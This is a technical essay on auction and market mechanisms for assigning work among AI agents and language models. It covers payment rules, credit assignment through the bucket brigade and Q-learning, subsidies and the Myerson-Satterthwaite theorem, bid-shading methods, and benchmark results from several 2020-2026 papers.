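| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
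| SPIQA (questions on scientific papers) | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than the best single model on four of the five, which is the clearest evidence that unreliable bids can make a market worse than no market. With the correction, it did better on all five.

Some of the gains are smaller than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3.8-point gain is about one answer. The 71.9 on MMLU-Pro includes a second correction that learns from the true answers during the test. Without that correction the score was 70.7, and splitting the questions into steps without any auction reached 70.0.

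The gain on SPIQA is more convincing. The two models there had different strengths: Grok found the right material 85.4% of the time, against 67.3% for Qwen, while Qwen did better at strict reasoning. The auction sent 81.1% of the retrieval work to Grok and about a third of the reasoning, the harder part, to Qwen. In MarketBench, the models' success rates were nearly equal, so better forecasts of average ability could improve the allocation less. On SciCode, the correction was trained on competition programming instead of scientific code, and the auction produced almost no gain.

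### Letting the platform predict

A platform can also ignore the agents' forecasts and make its own. In *IEMAS* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a platform predicts the speed, cost and quality of every available model on each incoming request. It learns from each completed request, using features such as the length of the text and how busy the model is.

One feature is whether the model has already handled the earlier part of the same conversation. If it has, it can reuse its stored calculations and answer faster and more cheaply. The platform measures this by comparing the new text with the last text it sent to that model. This is the kind of task-specific knowledge Hayek had in mind, but here the platform holds it.

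The platform then finds the assignment with the highest total value minus cost and sets clients' payments with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, so clients have no reason to misreport how much they value an answer. Liu and colleagues assume the models' reported costs are accurate, since the platform can count the tokens itself.

IEMAS's predictions were off by an average of about 10% for speed, 9% for cost and 7% for quality. The models in MarketBench underestimated their own token use about fivefold, but they were repairing software, which is far less predictable than the short conversations IEMAS handled. On one set of conversations, IEMAS also reused stored calculations in 80.2% of cases, compared with 53.1% for the next-best method.

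Liu and colleagues report 35% lower cost and up to 2.9 times lower latency, the delay before an answer starts. But compared with the cheapest competing router on each of three datasets, IEMAS cost 27% less, 16% less and 3% more. The 2.9-fold figure comes from comparing IEMAS with the slowest router on one dataset, where choosing a model at random was only 17% slower than IEMAS. The evidence for central prediction is good where the platform can observe what matters, such as stored calculations, but it is weaker as a general case for adding an auction.

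### Central values and private costs

In another design, a central model estimates what each agent's work would be worth, and the agents report only their costs. Gemp and colleagues describe *Markets, not planners* (Liu and others, August 2026) as working this way. In Gemp and colleagues' own market, each agent estimates its whole expected return, using trained bidding networks on top of frozen language models. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2026) places *Markets, not planners* among the markets with truthful payment rules.

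For example, suppose the central model values A's work at 8 and B's at 6, and their costs are 3 and 2. A wins because its margin of 5 is larger than B's margin of 4. The market pays A 4, the highest cost it could have reported and still won. As in a second-price auction, A has no reason to exaggerate its cost. The rule does not correct errors in the values, however. If the central model overvalues B's work at 8, B wins with a margin of 6, and the group gains 4 instead of 5.

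In *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026), companies that run language models bid their average cost of answering a query, and the platform checks whose answers meet a quality threshold. The lowest bidder that meets the threshold wins and receives the second-lowest bid. The paper proves that, with high probability, all but a vanishing share of queries go to the cheapest adequate company. That company's profit per query approaches the difference between its average cost and that of the next-cheapest. Users may pay more or less than under fixed prices, depending on the competition.

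*Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) extends the idea to jobs whose steps depend on one another. A coordinating program decides which companies qualify for each step and how to measure the work, and the companies report only their cost per unit. Reporting a higher cost never brings a company more work, and the payments ensure that a company does best by reporting its true cost.

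In these markets, bidders report something they can plausibly know. A company can work out its average cost from its bills, even if its model can't predict how many tokens one task will take. However, all knowledge of which agent suits which task has to come from the centre. Trivedi and colleagues point out that somebody must measure and maintain that knowledge, which becomes harder as more agents join.

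### Scoring bids by track record

Fradkin and Krishnan recommend keeping the agents' own forecasts but weighting them by past accuracy. Similarly, procurement buyers consider quality alongside price, and advertising auctions weight bids by the advertisement's likely relevance. An agent's score could combine how closely its past forecasts matched its results, its reputation on similar tasks, and how often an independent checker accepted its work.

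In the earlier example, suppose the auctioneer's records show that the overconfident agent's 95% forecasts came true only 60% of the time. Using 60% in the formula raises that agent's ask from $0.21 to $1.50, so the accurate agent wins at $0.63.

MarketBench did not test having the auctioneer apply the correction. It gave the record cards to the bidders, which could make poor use of them. Agora's results are the nearest evidence, and they favour correcting forecasts from outside. They also show the method's main weakness, which is that a record from one kind of work may not apply to another. A record may also not apply to a new version of the same model.

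An auctioneer with detailed enough records could also skip the bidding and assign the work directly. Bids are worth collecting only if they predict success better than the records do. An auctioneer can check this by looking at tasks on which the records give an agent the same chance of success, and seeing whether the agent succeeds more often when its forecast is higher. The models in MarketBench did poorly on a cruder version of this check: even with the record cards, their forecasts were slightly less accurate overall than the average success rate. Fradkin and Krishnan answer "probably not yet" to people wondering whether to replace their routing rules with a market.

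## Auctioning the right to act at each step

An agent in MarketBench bids for a whole job and collects its payment if the tests pass. A market can instead auction the right to take the next step, as on the grid where "Up" and "Down" agents compete to move a piece. After each step, the market auctions the new state, and the winner pays the agent that has just acted. Each agent therefore buys a state, acts on it and sells the resulting state. These payments pass the final reward back to earlier agents.

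### The bucket brigade

John Holland developed this kind of auction for programs made up of many if-then rules. Such a program may use many rules before anything succeeds, and must then work out which of the early ones helped. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) gives each rule a numerical strength. When several rules fit the current situation, each bids a fraction of its strength, and the highest bidders act. A winning rule pays its bid to the rules that set up the situation, and collects the bids of any rules that build on its work. Any outside reward goes to the rules active at that moment. Holland compared a rule to a middleman, who stays in business only if he sells for at least as much as he paid. According to *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014), the name "bucket brigade" refers to the chains of people who passed buckets of water to a fire.

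The rule for updating strengths turns out to be a familiar one. Suppose one rule acts at a time. Let S be its strength and k the fraction it bids, so that its bid is b = kS. After winning, it loses b and gains any reward r plus the next winner's bid b′. Its strength becomes S − b + r + b′, and multiplying by k gives its new bid:

b ← b + k [r + b′ − b]

This is the same correction that the warehouse robot applied to its Q-values, with k as the learning rate and no discounting. For example, a rule with a strength of 80 and a k of 1/16 bids 5. If it then collects 10, its strength rises to 85 and its next bid to about 5.3. If it keeps collecting 10, its bid climbs towards 10, the value of its turn. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) notes that the bucket brigade resembles this kind of learning, but that it credits the rules that triggered the winner, while Q-learning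 credits whatever action came just before.

Holland's scheme also keeps rules from profiting without contributing. Suppose a rule sends the message that triggers a valuable successor but doesn't bring about the conditions the successor needs. The successor often fails to act, and the rule then receives nothing for the bid it paid. Its strength falls until it stops winning auctions.

Credit moves back along the chain slowly, however. The first success strengthens only the last rule, the second strengthens the one before it, and a rule n steps from the end needs about n repetitions to gain strength. To speed this up, Holland proposed a general rule that stays active for a whole plan, such as "going home". Because this rule is active when the reward arrives and also passes credit to the rule that started the plan, credit can reach the start of the sequence by the next attempt.

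Holland's economy could also create money out of nothing, which may cause inflation, as Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber point out in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Later designs conserved credit by giving the seller exactly what the buyer paid. Eric Baum's Hayek machine also gave the winner ownership of the right to act until it sold that right to the next agent, and kept each agent's wealth separate from its bid.

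Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a version of the Hayek machine and tested it on a small maze in which two positions looked identical. The agents could tell the positions apart by writing to a one-bit memory. After about 1,000 attempts the agents solved the maze, and their population had shrunk from as many as 1,000 to 8. In one successful run, the agents reached a reward of 100 after six auctions. The winning bid was 100 in every auction, so even the first bid reflected the full value of the reward.

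The same program did much worse at copying a stack of coloured blocks. Five hand-written rules could handle stacks of 30 blocks, but when the program had to learn its own rules through the market, progress typically stopped at stacks of 5. Kwee and colleagues described keeping the machine stable as an art.

### What a turn is worth

According to the abstract of Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, the market price came to estimate future reward. Chang and colleagues proved in 2020 that, under the right payment rule, accurate prices are consistent with every agent's self-interest.

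In their market, an agent's valuation of a turn is the reward it gets immediately plus what it can expect from the sale:

valuation = r + γ × (highest bid in the next state)

Here r is the immediate reward, which is negative if the step brings only a penalty, and γ is the discount factor. If every agent in the next state bids its optimal Q-value there, the highest bid is the most that the group can earn from that state onwards. Discounting this bid and adding r gives the optimal Q-value of acting now, so the agent's valuation equals its Q-value. The same reasoning applies to every state, so the group follows the best possible policy if all agents bid their valuations.

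The agents still need a reason to bid their valuations, so Chang and colleagues use a second-price auction. As in the sale of a single task, no bid does better than the valuation. If all the other agents bid their Q-values, an agent's valuation is its own Q-value, so it can do no better than to bid that. Honest bidding is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs.

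An agent that thinks ahead may find a way around this. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the price in such auctions as part of the reward that an agent cannot game, because its own action does not affect it. But the agent also earns income from the sale, which depends on bids in the next auction, where it may itself bid. Gemp and colleagues therefore stress that the proof assumes myopic agents, which consider only the current transaction.

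The auction can also determine when the group stops working. In one of Gemp and colleagues' markets, language models write, check and refine solutions to mathematics problems, while a "submitter" bids to hand in the current answer. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the current one has a 60% chance of being right, so the submitter's valuation is 0.60. A refiner that spends 0.05 to raise the chance to 70% has a valuation of 0.65 and wins the turn. If it could raise the chance only to 63%, its valuation would be 0.58, and the group would submit the current answer.

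### A chain of three steps

Suppose a job takes three steps, each costing 0.1, and finishing it brings a reward of 1, with no discounting. The last step is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An agent taking the second step can then sell the job for 0.9, so that step is worth 0.8, and by the same reasoning the first is worth 0.7. An agent that moves the job backwards from the second step to the first would also pay 0.1 but could then sell the job for only 0.7. It would value the move at 0.6 and lose to the agent bidding 0.8.

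Now give every agent a clone, a second agent with the same abilities. The clone has the same valuation and makes the same bid, so the second-highest bid equals the highest:

| Step | Winner pays | Cost of the step | Winner receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 from the next winner | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 from the next winner | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 as the final reward | 0 |

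The agents keep none of the group's gain of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, which all goes to whoever sold the first turn. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) builds a language-model market on Holland's payment rule, and in that market the first winner pays "the house".

Agents that start with no idea of these values have to learn them from the end of the chain backwards. Suppose all bids start at 0, each agent replaces its valuation with the latest result, and agents with negative valuations still bid 0:

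| After run | Valuation of step 1 | Valuation of step 2 | Valuation of step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The reward takes three runs to reach the first agent, which matches Holland's estimate. Before then, the first agent loses 0.1 on every run. If it stopped bidding after the first loss, the chain would never form, so the market has to keep agents trying or give them enough money to survive the early losses.

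### What the clones are for

Without clones, a second-price auction takes in less than the seller should receive. If the last agent bids 0.9 and its nearest rival bids 0.5, the buyer pays 0.5, but the second agent needs to receive 0.9 to value its turn correctly. Someone has to supply the missing 0.4. With clones the two bids are equal, and the buyer's payment covers the seller's receipt exactly. (When there is discounting, Chang and colleagues shrink the seller's receipt by the discount factor, so the two are equal before that adjustment.)

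Honest bidding is still an equilibrium when agents are cloned. An agent that lowers its bid loses the turn to its clone and earns 0, and one that raises its bid still pays the clone's bid and earns 0. But separate owners have little reason to join a market without profits. Gemp and colleagues add that no owner would clone its own agent and give up its profit. The lack of profit matters little when one owner runs the whole team, since clones are easy to make and the owner collects the reward anyway.

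Clones also show how closely this market resembles ordinary reinforcement learning. When the price equals the winner's own bid, the winner's profit is

r + γ × (highest bid in the next state) − its own bid

The agent's profit is the bracketed error term in the Q-value correction. The bid was too low if the profit is positive and too high if it is negative, so an agent that adjusts its bid until its profit is zero is doing much the same as Q-learning. For a single owner, the market is largely a different way to organise a known method. It offers something new when the agents have separate owners or know things about their own work that a central learner cannot see, but clones are hardest to get in those cases.

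### Three payment rules

Chang and colleagues compared three ways to settle each sale. In the example below, the last agent in the chain values its turn at 0.9, its only rival values it at 0.5, and both bid honestly. The last column gives the valuation the second agent would form from what it receives. The correct valuation is 0.8.

| Rule | Winner pays | Previous winner receives | Money from outside | Second agent's valuation |
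|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Its own bid, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Vickrey | The second-highest bid, 0.5 | The highest bid, 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | The second-highest bid, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

The bucket brigade looks best in this table only because the bids are honest. A formula set the bids of Holland's rules, but an agent that can choose its own bid would bid just over 0.5. The second agent would then receive about as little as it does under the credit-conserving rule.

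Under the Vickrey rule, the buyer has a reason to bid honestly and the seller learns what its work was worth, but the rule needs a subsidy. The credit-conserving version removes the subsidy and still gives the buyer no reason to misstate its valuation in a single sale, but it understates the value of the earlier work. This error can build up along a chain until early agents cannot cover their costs.

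If the last agent has a clone that also bids 0.9, the winner pays 0.9 and the previous winner receives 0.9 under all three rules. Under the bucket brigade, an agent that bids less than its valuation loses to its clone. The choice of rule still matters because real markets seldom have perfect clones and agents make mistakes while learning.

### Bubbles and bad equilibria

Under the Vickrey rule, a winner can bid far too much without reducing its profit. Suppose the last agent in the chain bids 5 for a turn worth 0.9, and its rival bids 0.5. The winner pays 0.5 and makes a profit of 0.4, the same as if it had bid 0.9, so it has no incentive to lower its bid. But the second agent now receives 5 and raises its valuation to 4.9. The first agent can then sell its work for up to 4.9 and values its own turn at 4.8.

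Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble because the bids are no longer tied to any reward. The bubble also leads to bad decisions. Suppose another agent could finish the job in one step for a reward of 2, at a cost of 0.1. Its valuation is 1.9, so it loses to the first agent, whose valuation is 4.8, even though the three-step route is worth only 0.7.

An agent that thinks ahead could create a bubble deliberately. If it wins both the second and third steps, it can bid 5 for the third and collect that 5 as the seller of the second. If a clone bids 0.9 for the third step, the agent pays only 0.9, and the other 4.1 comes from outside the market. Under the credit-conserving rule, the agent would receive the same 0.9 that it paid, so the inflated bid would earn it nothing.

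A clone corrects an agent's inflated bid only if it makes the same mistake. If both copies bid 5, the winner pays 5 for a turn worth 0.9, loses 4.1 and learns to bid less. Chang and colleagues explain in a later paper that they arranged this by having a single network produce both bids. If training rewarded the pair for their joint profit, however, both copies could bid low and keep the difference, so each has to learn as though the other's bid were fixed.

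The agents may also settle on an inefficient equilibrium. Suppose two agents value a turn at 1 and 2, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first agent wins, pays nothing and earns 1. To win, the second would have to bid more than 100 and pay 100, for a loss of 98. Neither gains by changing its bid, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, with welfare of 1 instead of the possible 2.

Agents that reasoned carefully would avoid this outcome. In a job with a known last step, an agent's valuation at that step is its reward, and no bid ever does better than bidding that valuation. Once agents bid their valuations at the last step, the same argument applies to the step before it, and so on back to the start. But agents that learn by trial don't reason this way. If the second agent tries a bid of 50, it loses and earns 0, just as it did with a bid of 0, so it gets no feedback that would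 lead it to a winning bid. The first agent has to change its bid instead, and its bid of 100 is riskier than it needs to be. If the second agent bids 60 during random exploration, the first pays 60 for a turn worth 1 and has a strong reason to lower its bid.

### The 2020 experiments

Chang and colleagues tried these markets on five problems, using small neural networks as bidders. The simplest, Market Bandit, is a single auction with nothing to sell afterwards, so it tests only whether agents learn to bid their valuations. This is harder than the theory suggests, because the best agent in a second-price auction earns the same from any bid above the runner-up's. Its rewards therefore don't determine exactly what it should bid. Adding a clone with the same valuation removes this range of equally good bids.

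Chain and Duality add steps, so the agents must also learn what their work will sell for. In these small problems, the learned bids matched the agents' real values most closely when every agent had a clone. Chang and colleagues then used clones with the credit-conserving rule in Two Rooms to test how well the market adapts to a new goal.

In the grid world Two Rooms, a program first learned to reach a green goal and then had to reach a blue one. Each agent in the market controlled one ready-made skill: opening a red door, going to the green goal, or going to the blue goal. Chang and colleagues report in a plain-language account that the market learned the new task much more efficiently than a single policy choosing among the same three skills. It also outperformed a single policy that had to learn every movement. The single policy with the skills changed a larger share of its network weights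 than the market did when the goal switched, which suggests that learning the new goal disrupted what it already knew.

Mental Rotation used images of handwritten digits that had been shifted or rotated. Each agent applied one fixed transformation, and the only reward depended on whether an existing classifier then recognised the digit. The 60,000 training digits, each distorted in eight ways, gave 480,000 possible starting images. The agents learned to combine their transformations to return the digits to a familiar position, without being told how any image had been distorted.

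These results show that the mechanism works in small, controlled settings. The skills in Two Rooms and the transformations in Mental Rotation were fixed in advance, so the agents only had to learn when to bid. Since every agent had the same owner, nobody tested whether the market would work with bidders that had their own interests.

### Why a market might adapt faster

A year later, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues tried to explain the faster adaptation in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021). They compared a learning program to a restaurant's staff. If customers complain about the meat in a burrito, the cook who adds the meat should change what they do, but the cook who heats the tortillas should not.

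Many standard methods don't learn about each action separately. PPO, a widely used method that trains a policy directly, converts its scores for the actions into probabilities that add up to 1, so changing one action's probability affects the others. In the market, each agent updates its bid using only its own reward, the next highest bid and the price it paid.

The tests used chains of up to three decisions, with ten runs for each method. In one test, the best sequence was A, B, C during training, and only the last decision had to change afterwards. The market and PPO learned the original task at about the same speed, but the market adapted to the new one 13.9 times as efficiently. This was the largest gap in the study, and gaps tended to be smaller when the change came earlier in the sequence. PPO seemed to unlearn its first two decisions, which were still correct, and then relearn them.

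Another test switched between two tasks that needed different actions. When training returned to the first task, the market recovered more than ten times as efficiently as PPO. A version of PPO with a separate network for each action did as well as the market here, though it had been slower in the earlier tests. Separate networks alone therefore seem to explain the market's advantage over PPO in this test.

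The larger claim also doesn't depend on a market. Chang and colleagues prove that Q-learning has the same independence if each action's value comes from its own table column or its own network, as long as the sequence of decisions never loops back on itself. They say existing methods could easily be adapted this way. The experiments are therefore good evidence for updating each decision separately, but weaker evidence for using auctions to do it.

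### Selling the whole state

In all of these markets, the winner buys everything at once. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, see this as the main difference between these markets and real economies. They call such a market "deep" because a single good passes through a long line of owners. In a real economy, a pencil maker buys wood and graphite, and doesn't have to buy the whole world and work out its value.

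Suppose a group of language models is writing a report that is worth 0.80 as it stands. One agent can redraw a chart at a cost of 0.01, which would raise the report's value to 0.85, a net gain of 0.04. To do it, the agent has to win an auction for the whole report at about 0.80, so it needs that much money and has to estimate the value of text it knows nothing about. A 10% error in that estimate would be 0.08, twice the net gain from the chart.

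Selling the whole state also prevents agents from working in parallel. While one agent redraws the chart, no other agent can correct the text, because only one agent can own the report at a time. Gemp and colleagues list this as a limitation of their market. A job with ten independent one-minute tasks takes at least ten minutes, however many agents are available.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a "wide" market, which splits the state into separate goods. Agents buy small quantities of the goods they need, transform them and sell what they make. An agent can then work out its bids from the prices of its own products. If a mill gets four planks from a log and planks sell for 3 each, it can pay up to 12, minus the cost of sawing, for one more log. The price of a plank reflects what furniture makers can earn from it, so the value of a final product affects the price of every good used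 to make it.

This reintroduces the difficulties of selling a batch of tasks. Agents may want goods only in combination. For example, an agent may be able to use the chart only if it also has the data behind it. There may then be no prices that support the best allocation. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that computing an equilibrium is often intractable, and they assume a procedure that finds one.

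Ownership is also harder to define when agents see only part of the situation. If two agents buy different parts of what they can observe, it isn't clear which parts of the underlying state each one owns. For example, two agents editing different paragraphs may both depend on a definition that neither bought, and if one changes it, the other's work loses value. Selling the whole state avoids this problem because the current owner bears the consequences of every change until it sells.

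The proposal included no experiments and left open how standard reinforcement learning problems would fit into a wide market. *Price recursion is the rational theory of reward*, a later post by Sudhir, shows that when a single unit of one good moves through the economy unchanged, its price follows the same recursion as the value of a state in reinforcement learning. With several goods, the price of each good is the sum of its value in all its later uses. A well-functioning market should reach these prices, but the post doesn't derive them from agents pursuing their own profit with limited budgets. Chang and colleagues' proof does start from what each agent gains, but it covers only a market that sells one thing at a time.

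## Choosing a payment rule when competition is weak

Chang and colleagues' proof relies on cloned agents. Separate owners have no reason to supply clones, because clones reduce every winner's profit to zero. Owners will also try to stop competitors from copying their agents. Gemp and colleagues therefore studied what happens without clones and how much competition a market of separately owned agents needs.

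The agents differ in what their work costs and in how much the next buyer will pay for it. The better of two agents can therefore bid less than the work is worth to it and still win, which gives it a reason to take part.

### One buyer at each step

Gemp and colleagues first tested an artificial translation market with no competition. Each job starts in one language and earns $1 when it reaches its target language. Each agent can move a job along one link between two languages. Translating from French to English costs $0.50 directly but $0.02 through Spanish. The cheapest route from French to Korean goes through Spanish and English and costs $0.04.

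With one agent per link, only the Spanish-English translator can buy a job in Spanish. Economists call a market with a single buyer a monopsony. A monopsony can also arise where two agents could buy. For example, two agents can translate a job in German, but only one of them translates it into a language that leads to its target, so the other bids nothing.

The Spanish-English translator learned to value a job in Spanish at about $0.88. The payment rule determines how much of this reaches the agent that translated the job into Spanish:

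| Rule | The only buyer pays | The previous agent receives | The platform adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price (Vickrey) | $0 | $0.88 | $0.88 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| First-price (bucket brigade) | Almost $0 | Almost $0 | $0 |

The second-price rule keeps the chain going only because the platform pays most of the value of a $1 job at a single step.

Under the other two rules, the market collapsed. The French-Spanish translator paid for its work, received almost nothing and went bankrupt. So did the English-German translator, whose only useful buyer also paid almost nothing. When the English-German translator left, the agents buying jobs in English had one fewer rival, so some became the only buyer for certain jobs and cut their bids. The failures spread back along the routes until none worked, because every step costs something.

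Chang and colleagues saw an early version of this in their Chain problem, where the only reward was 0.8 at the far end. Without clones, bids fell close to zero under both credit-conserving rules.

Bids don't have to fall to zero to break a chain. In the earlier three-step job, each step costs 0.1 and finishing brings a reward of 1. Suppose that every winner bids the same share of its valuation and pays its own bid:

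| Share of valuation bid | Value of step 3 | Value of step 2 | Value of step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

If bids are half of valuations, adding one more step at the start would make the first turn worth about −0.06. No agent would begin the job, even though completing it would still earn the group 0.6, so longer chains need stronger competition.

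### Why some rule always falls short

The subsidy reflects a general problem. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes a theorem that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 about a buyer and a seller whose private valuations are drawn independently from overlapping ranges. No rule for trading between them can at once secure every worthwhile trade, give both sides a reason to report their valuations honestly, leave both willing to take part and balance its budget.

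Suppose the seller's cost is 0.3 and the buyer's valuation is 0.8. The buyer has no reason to understate its valuation if it pays 0.3, the lowest valuation at which the trade would still happen. By the same logic, the seller has no reason to overstate its cost if it receives 0.8. Using both payments requires a subsidy of 0.5 from outside the trade.

The theorem does not apply exactly to a chain of auctions, because the seller has already done its work and cannot refuse the sale. But the same gap exists between what an honest buyer pays and what the seller needs to receive.

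*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) also describes the best-known way around the theorem, which McAfee proposed in 1992. When there are many buyers and sellers, the market can cancel the least valuable trade if necessary and use the bids from that trade to set the price for all the others. This balances the budget and loses at most one trade, which matters little when there are hundreds. But in a chain, each step has only one trade, so cancelling it would leave that step with none.

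Paying the subsidy is another option. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) notes that efficient trade becomes possible if an outside party covers the deficit, and works out what share of the gains a fixed subsidy can guarantee. A single owner who profits from the finished job might accept this, but a platform serving other people's agents may not, especially since a lone buyer that pays zero can bid any amount.

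Gemp and colleagues therefore chose the first-price rule, which needs no subsidy, for their other experiments. Trivedi and colleagues point out another advantage of this rule. The winner knows its own bid, so it doesn't have to trust the platform to report the runner-up's bid truthfully, as it would under a second-price rule. The disadvantage is that agents have to learn how far to shade their bids.

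### What competitors restore

Gemp and colleagues then put several translators on each link, with costs ranging from half to one and a half times the original. Buyers now had to bid above zero to win, the earlier translators received enough to cover their costs, and the market again found the $0.04 route from French to Korean. Success rates rose with the number of competitors under all three payment rules.

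With only two agents per link, two of the four learning methods kept the first-price market running and two did poorly. With four agents per link, all the methods worked. But extra agents help only if they compete. Two translators that both learned to keep their bids low would leave the chain short of money, much as a single translator does.

### Learning how far to shade

The small neural network that sets each agent's bids estimates two quantities. One is the agent's valuation of the current state, which the network learns from what the agent later receives minus its costs. The other is a shading factor between 0 and 1, and the bid is the valuation multiplied by this factor.

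Methods that treat shading as a separate problem use only whether the agent won or lost. *Optimizing Bidding Strategies in First-Price Auctions in Binary Feedback Setting with Predictions* (2025) studies the same kind of feedback, in which a bidder never sees the winning bid. The agent looks for the lowest shading factor that would still win.

**Mirror descent** lowers the factor after every win and raises it after every loss:

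- after a win, new target = factor × e^(−η)
- after a loss, new target = factor × e^(+η)

The step size η is the agent's estimate of how much its valuation varies. With a factor of 0.60 and a step of 0.1, the target becomes 0.54 after a win and 0.66 after a loss. The network then moves towards that target.

**Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution over the threshold, draws a value from it and bids that value. Even if the distribution is centred on the true threshold, half of the bids fall below it and lose. With only one rival, a less suitable agent then wins half the sales, which often broke the chain.

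**The Bayes-optimal method** uses the same distribution but chooses the factor with the highest expected margin, which is (1 − factor) × chance of winning. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 40% chance of winning at 0.5 and a 90% chance at 0.8. The expected margins are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so it bids at 0.5 even though it expects to lose. When it does lose, the result confirms its belief, so it becomes more certain without ever finding out where the threshold is.

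PPO, the standard method that Chang and colleagues also used, draws a factor at random, then makes that factor more likely if the profit beats a running average and less likely if it doesn't. Early in training, bids are low and winners earn good margins, so the average rises to, say, 0.30. Then rivals start bidding more, and winning leaves a margin of only 0.20. An agent that tries a higher factor now earns 0 if it loses and 0.20 if it wins, both below the average. Either result makes the higher factor less likely, so the agent underbids when it needs to bid more.

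This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A running average that is too high also counts against low bids, and a low bid that loses looks worse than a high bid that wins. With enough samples of both, the agent should still learn to bid higher. The problem probably arises when it rarely tries the higher bids.

Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, found a similar failure in simpler relatives of PPO. Their agents bid in repeated first-price auctions and started well above the winning threshold. With one actor-critic method, all three runs at one learning rate improved, then dropped to almost zero reward and stayed there. Once nearly all of an agent's bids lose and earn zero, the rewards give it little indication of which way to change its bids. Limiting the size of each update kept the simplest method, REINFORCE, at a high reward in every run, but some actor-critic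 runs still collapsed.

Mirror descent avoids this trap because every loss raises the next bid. But its steps up and down are the same size, so the factor should settle only when wins and losses are about equally common. A better agent would then still lose often to a slightly worse one.

### Three language-model markets

Gemp and colleagues tried their market on two kinds of research question and on mathematics problems. For the News Market, they had a language model invent 1,000 corporate scandals, each with an encyclopedia article, a technical abstract, a news story and a social-media post. Because the scandals are fictional, a model cannot answer from memory. Each question gives one clue, and answering it requires following names from one document to the next. Two agents compete to search each type of source, one with narrow queries and one with broad ones, and a "sales agent" writes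 the answer.

HotpotQA is an existing set of questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Here those two are mixed with eight irrelevant ones. Ten agents each see one paragraph, and three others compete to write the answer.

The baseline is a single agent that reasons, searches and answers by itself, within the same step limit. The small model is Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which every agent in these two markets also uses, and the larger model is Gemini 3.1 Pro. The markets' success rates are from the last 100 tasks of training, and all costs are in US cents per task.

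| Method | News Market success | Cost | HotpotQA success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market, mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |
| Market, PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |
| Single agent, small model | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| Single agent, larger model | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |

In the News Market, mirror descent beat a single agent using the same model by 25 points and scored within about 5 points of the larger model at a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, it matched the small single agent but cost eight times as much.

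The PPO markets did much worse than either single agent. They also took fewer steps, 1.85 per task in the News Market compared with 3.12 for mirror descent. Underbidding should have this effect, because an agent that expects a low price for its evidence has little reason to gather any.

The third test used Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and the market described earlier, in which refiners compete with a "submitter" that bids to hand in the current answer. The agents used a stronger model, Gemini 3.5 Flash.

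| Method | Correct answers | Refinements per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, no refinement | 69.17% | 0 |
| Always refine once | 70.54% | 1 |
| Always refine twice | 71.80% | 2 |
| Model prompted to decide when to refine | 72.59% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.83% | 0.28 |

The auction beat the prompted model by 2.24 points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, but both methods answered the same problems, and the difference is statistically significant in a test that accounts for this. The bidders here learned with PPO, so PPO doesn't always fail. The number of refinements measures only part of the computation, since it leaves out the checking and the model that scores the candidate solutions.

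### What the central assessor does and costs

Gemp and colleagues also use that scoring model, which they call the assessor, in the other two markets, the News Market and HotpotQA. Before each auction, it reads the work so far and scores each agent from 0 to 10 for how useful it would be next. The bidding networks look up a bid from that score and a marker for whether the agent already owns the state, without seeing the text.

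The assessor accounts for about half of the market's cost in the News Market and about 94% on HotpotQA:

| Cost per task, in cents | News Market | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Market without the assessor | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| Market with the assessor | 0.102 | 0.344 |
| Single agent, small model | 0.035 | 0.042 |

Gemp and colleagues report that the market was 19.7 times cheaper than the larger model in the News Market and 86.9 times cheaper on HotpotQA. Those figures leave out the assessor, and including it reduces them to 10.4 and 4.9. On HotpotQA, including the assessor raises the market's cost from less than half that of the small single agent to eight times as much. A buyer has to pay for the whole system, so the figures that include the assessor are the relevant ones.

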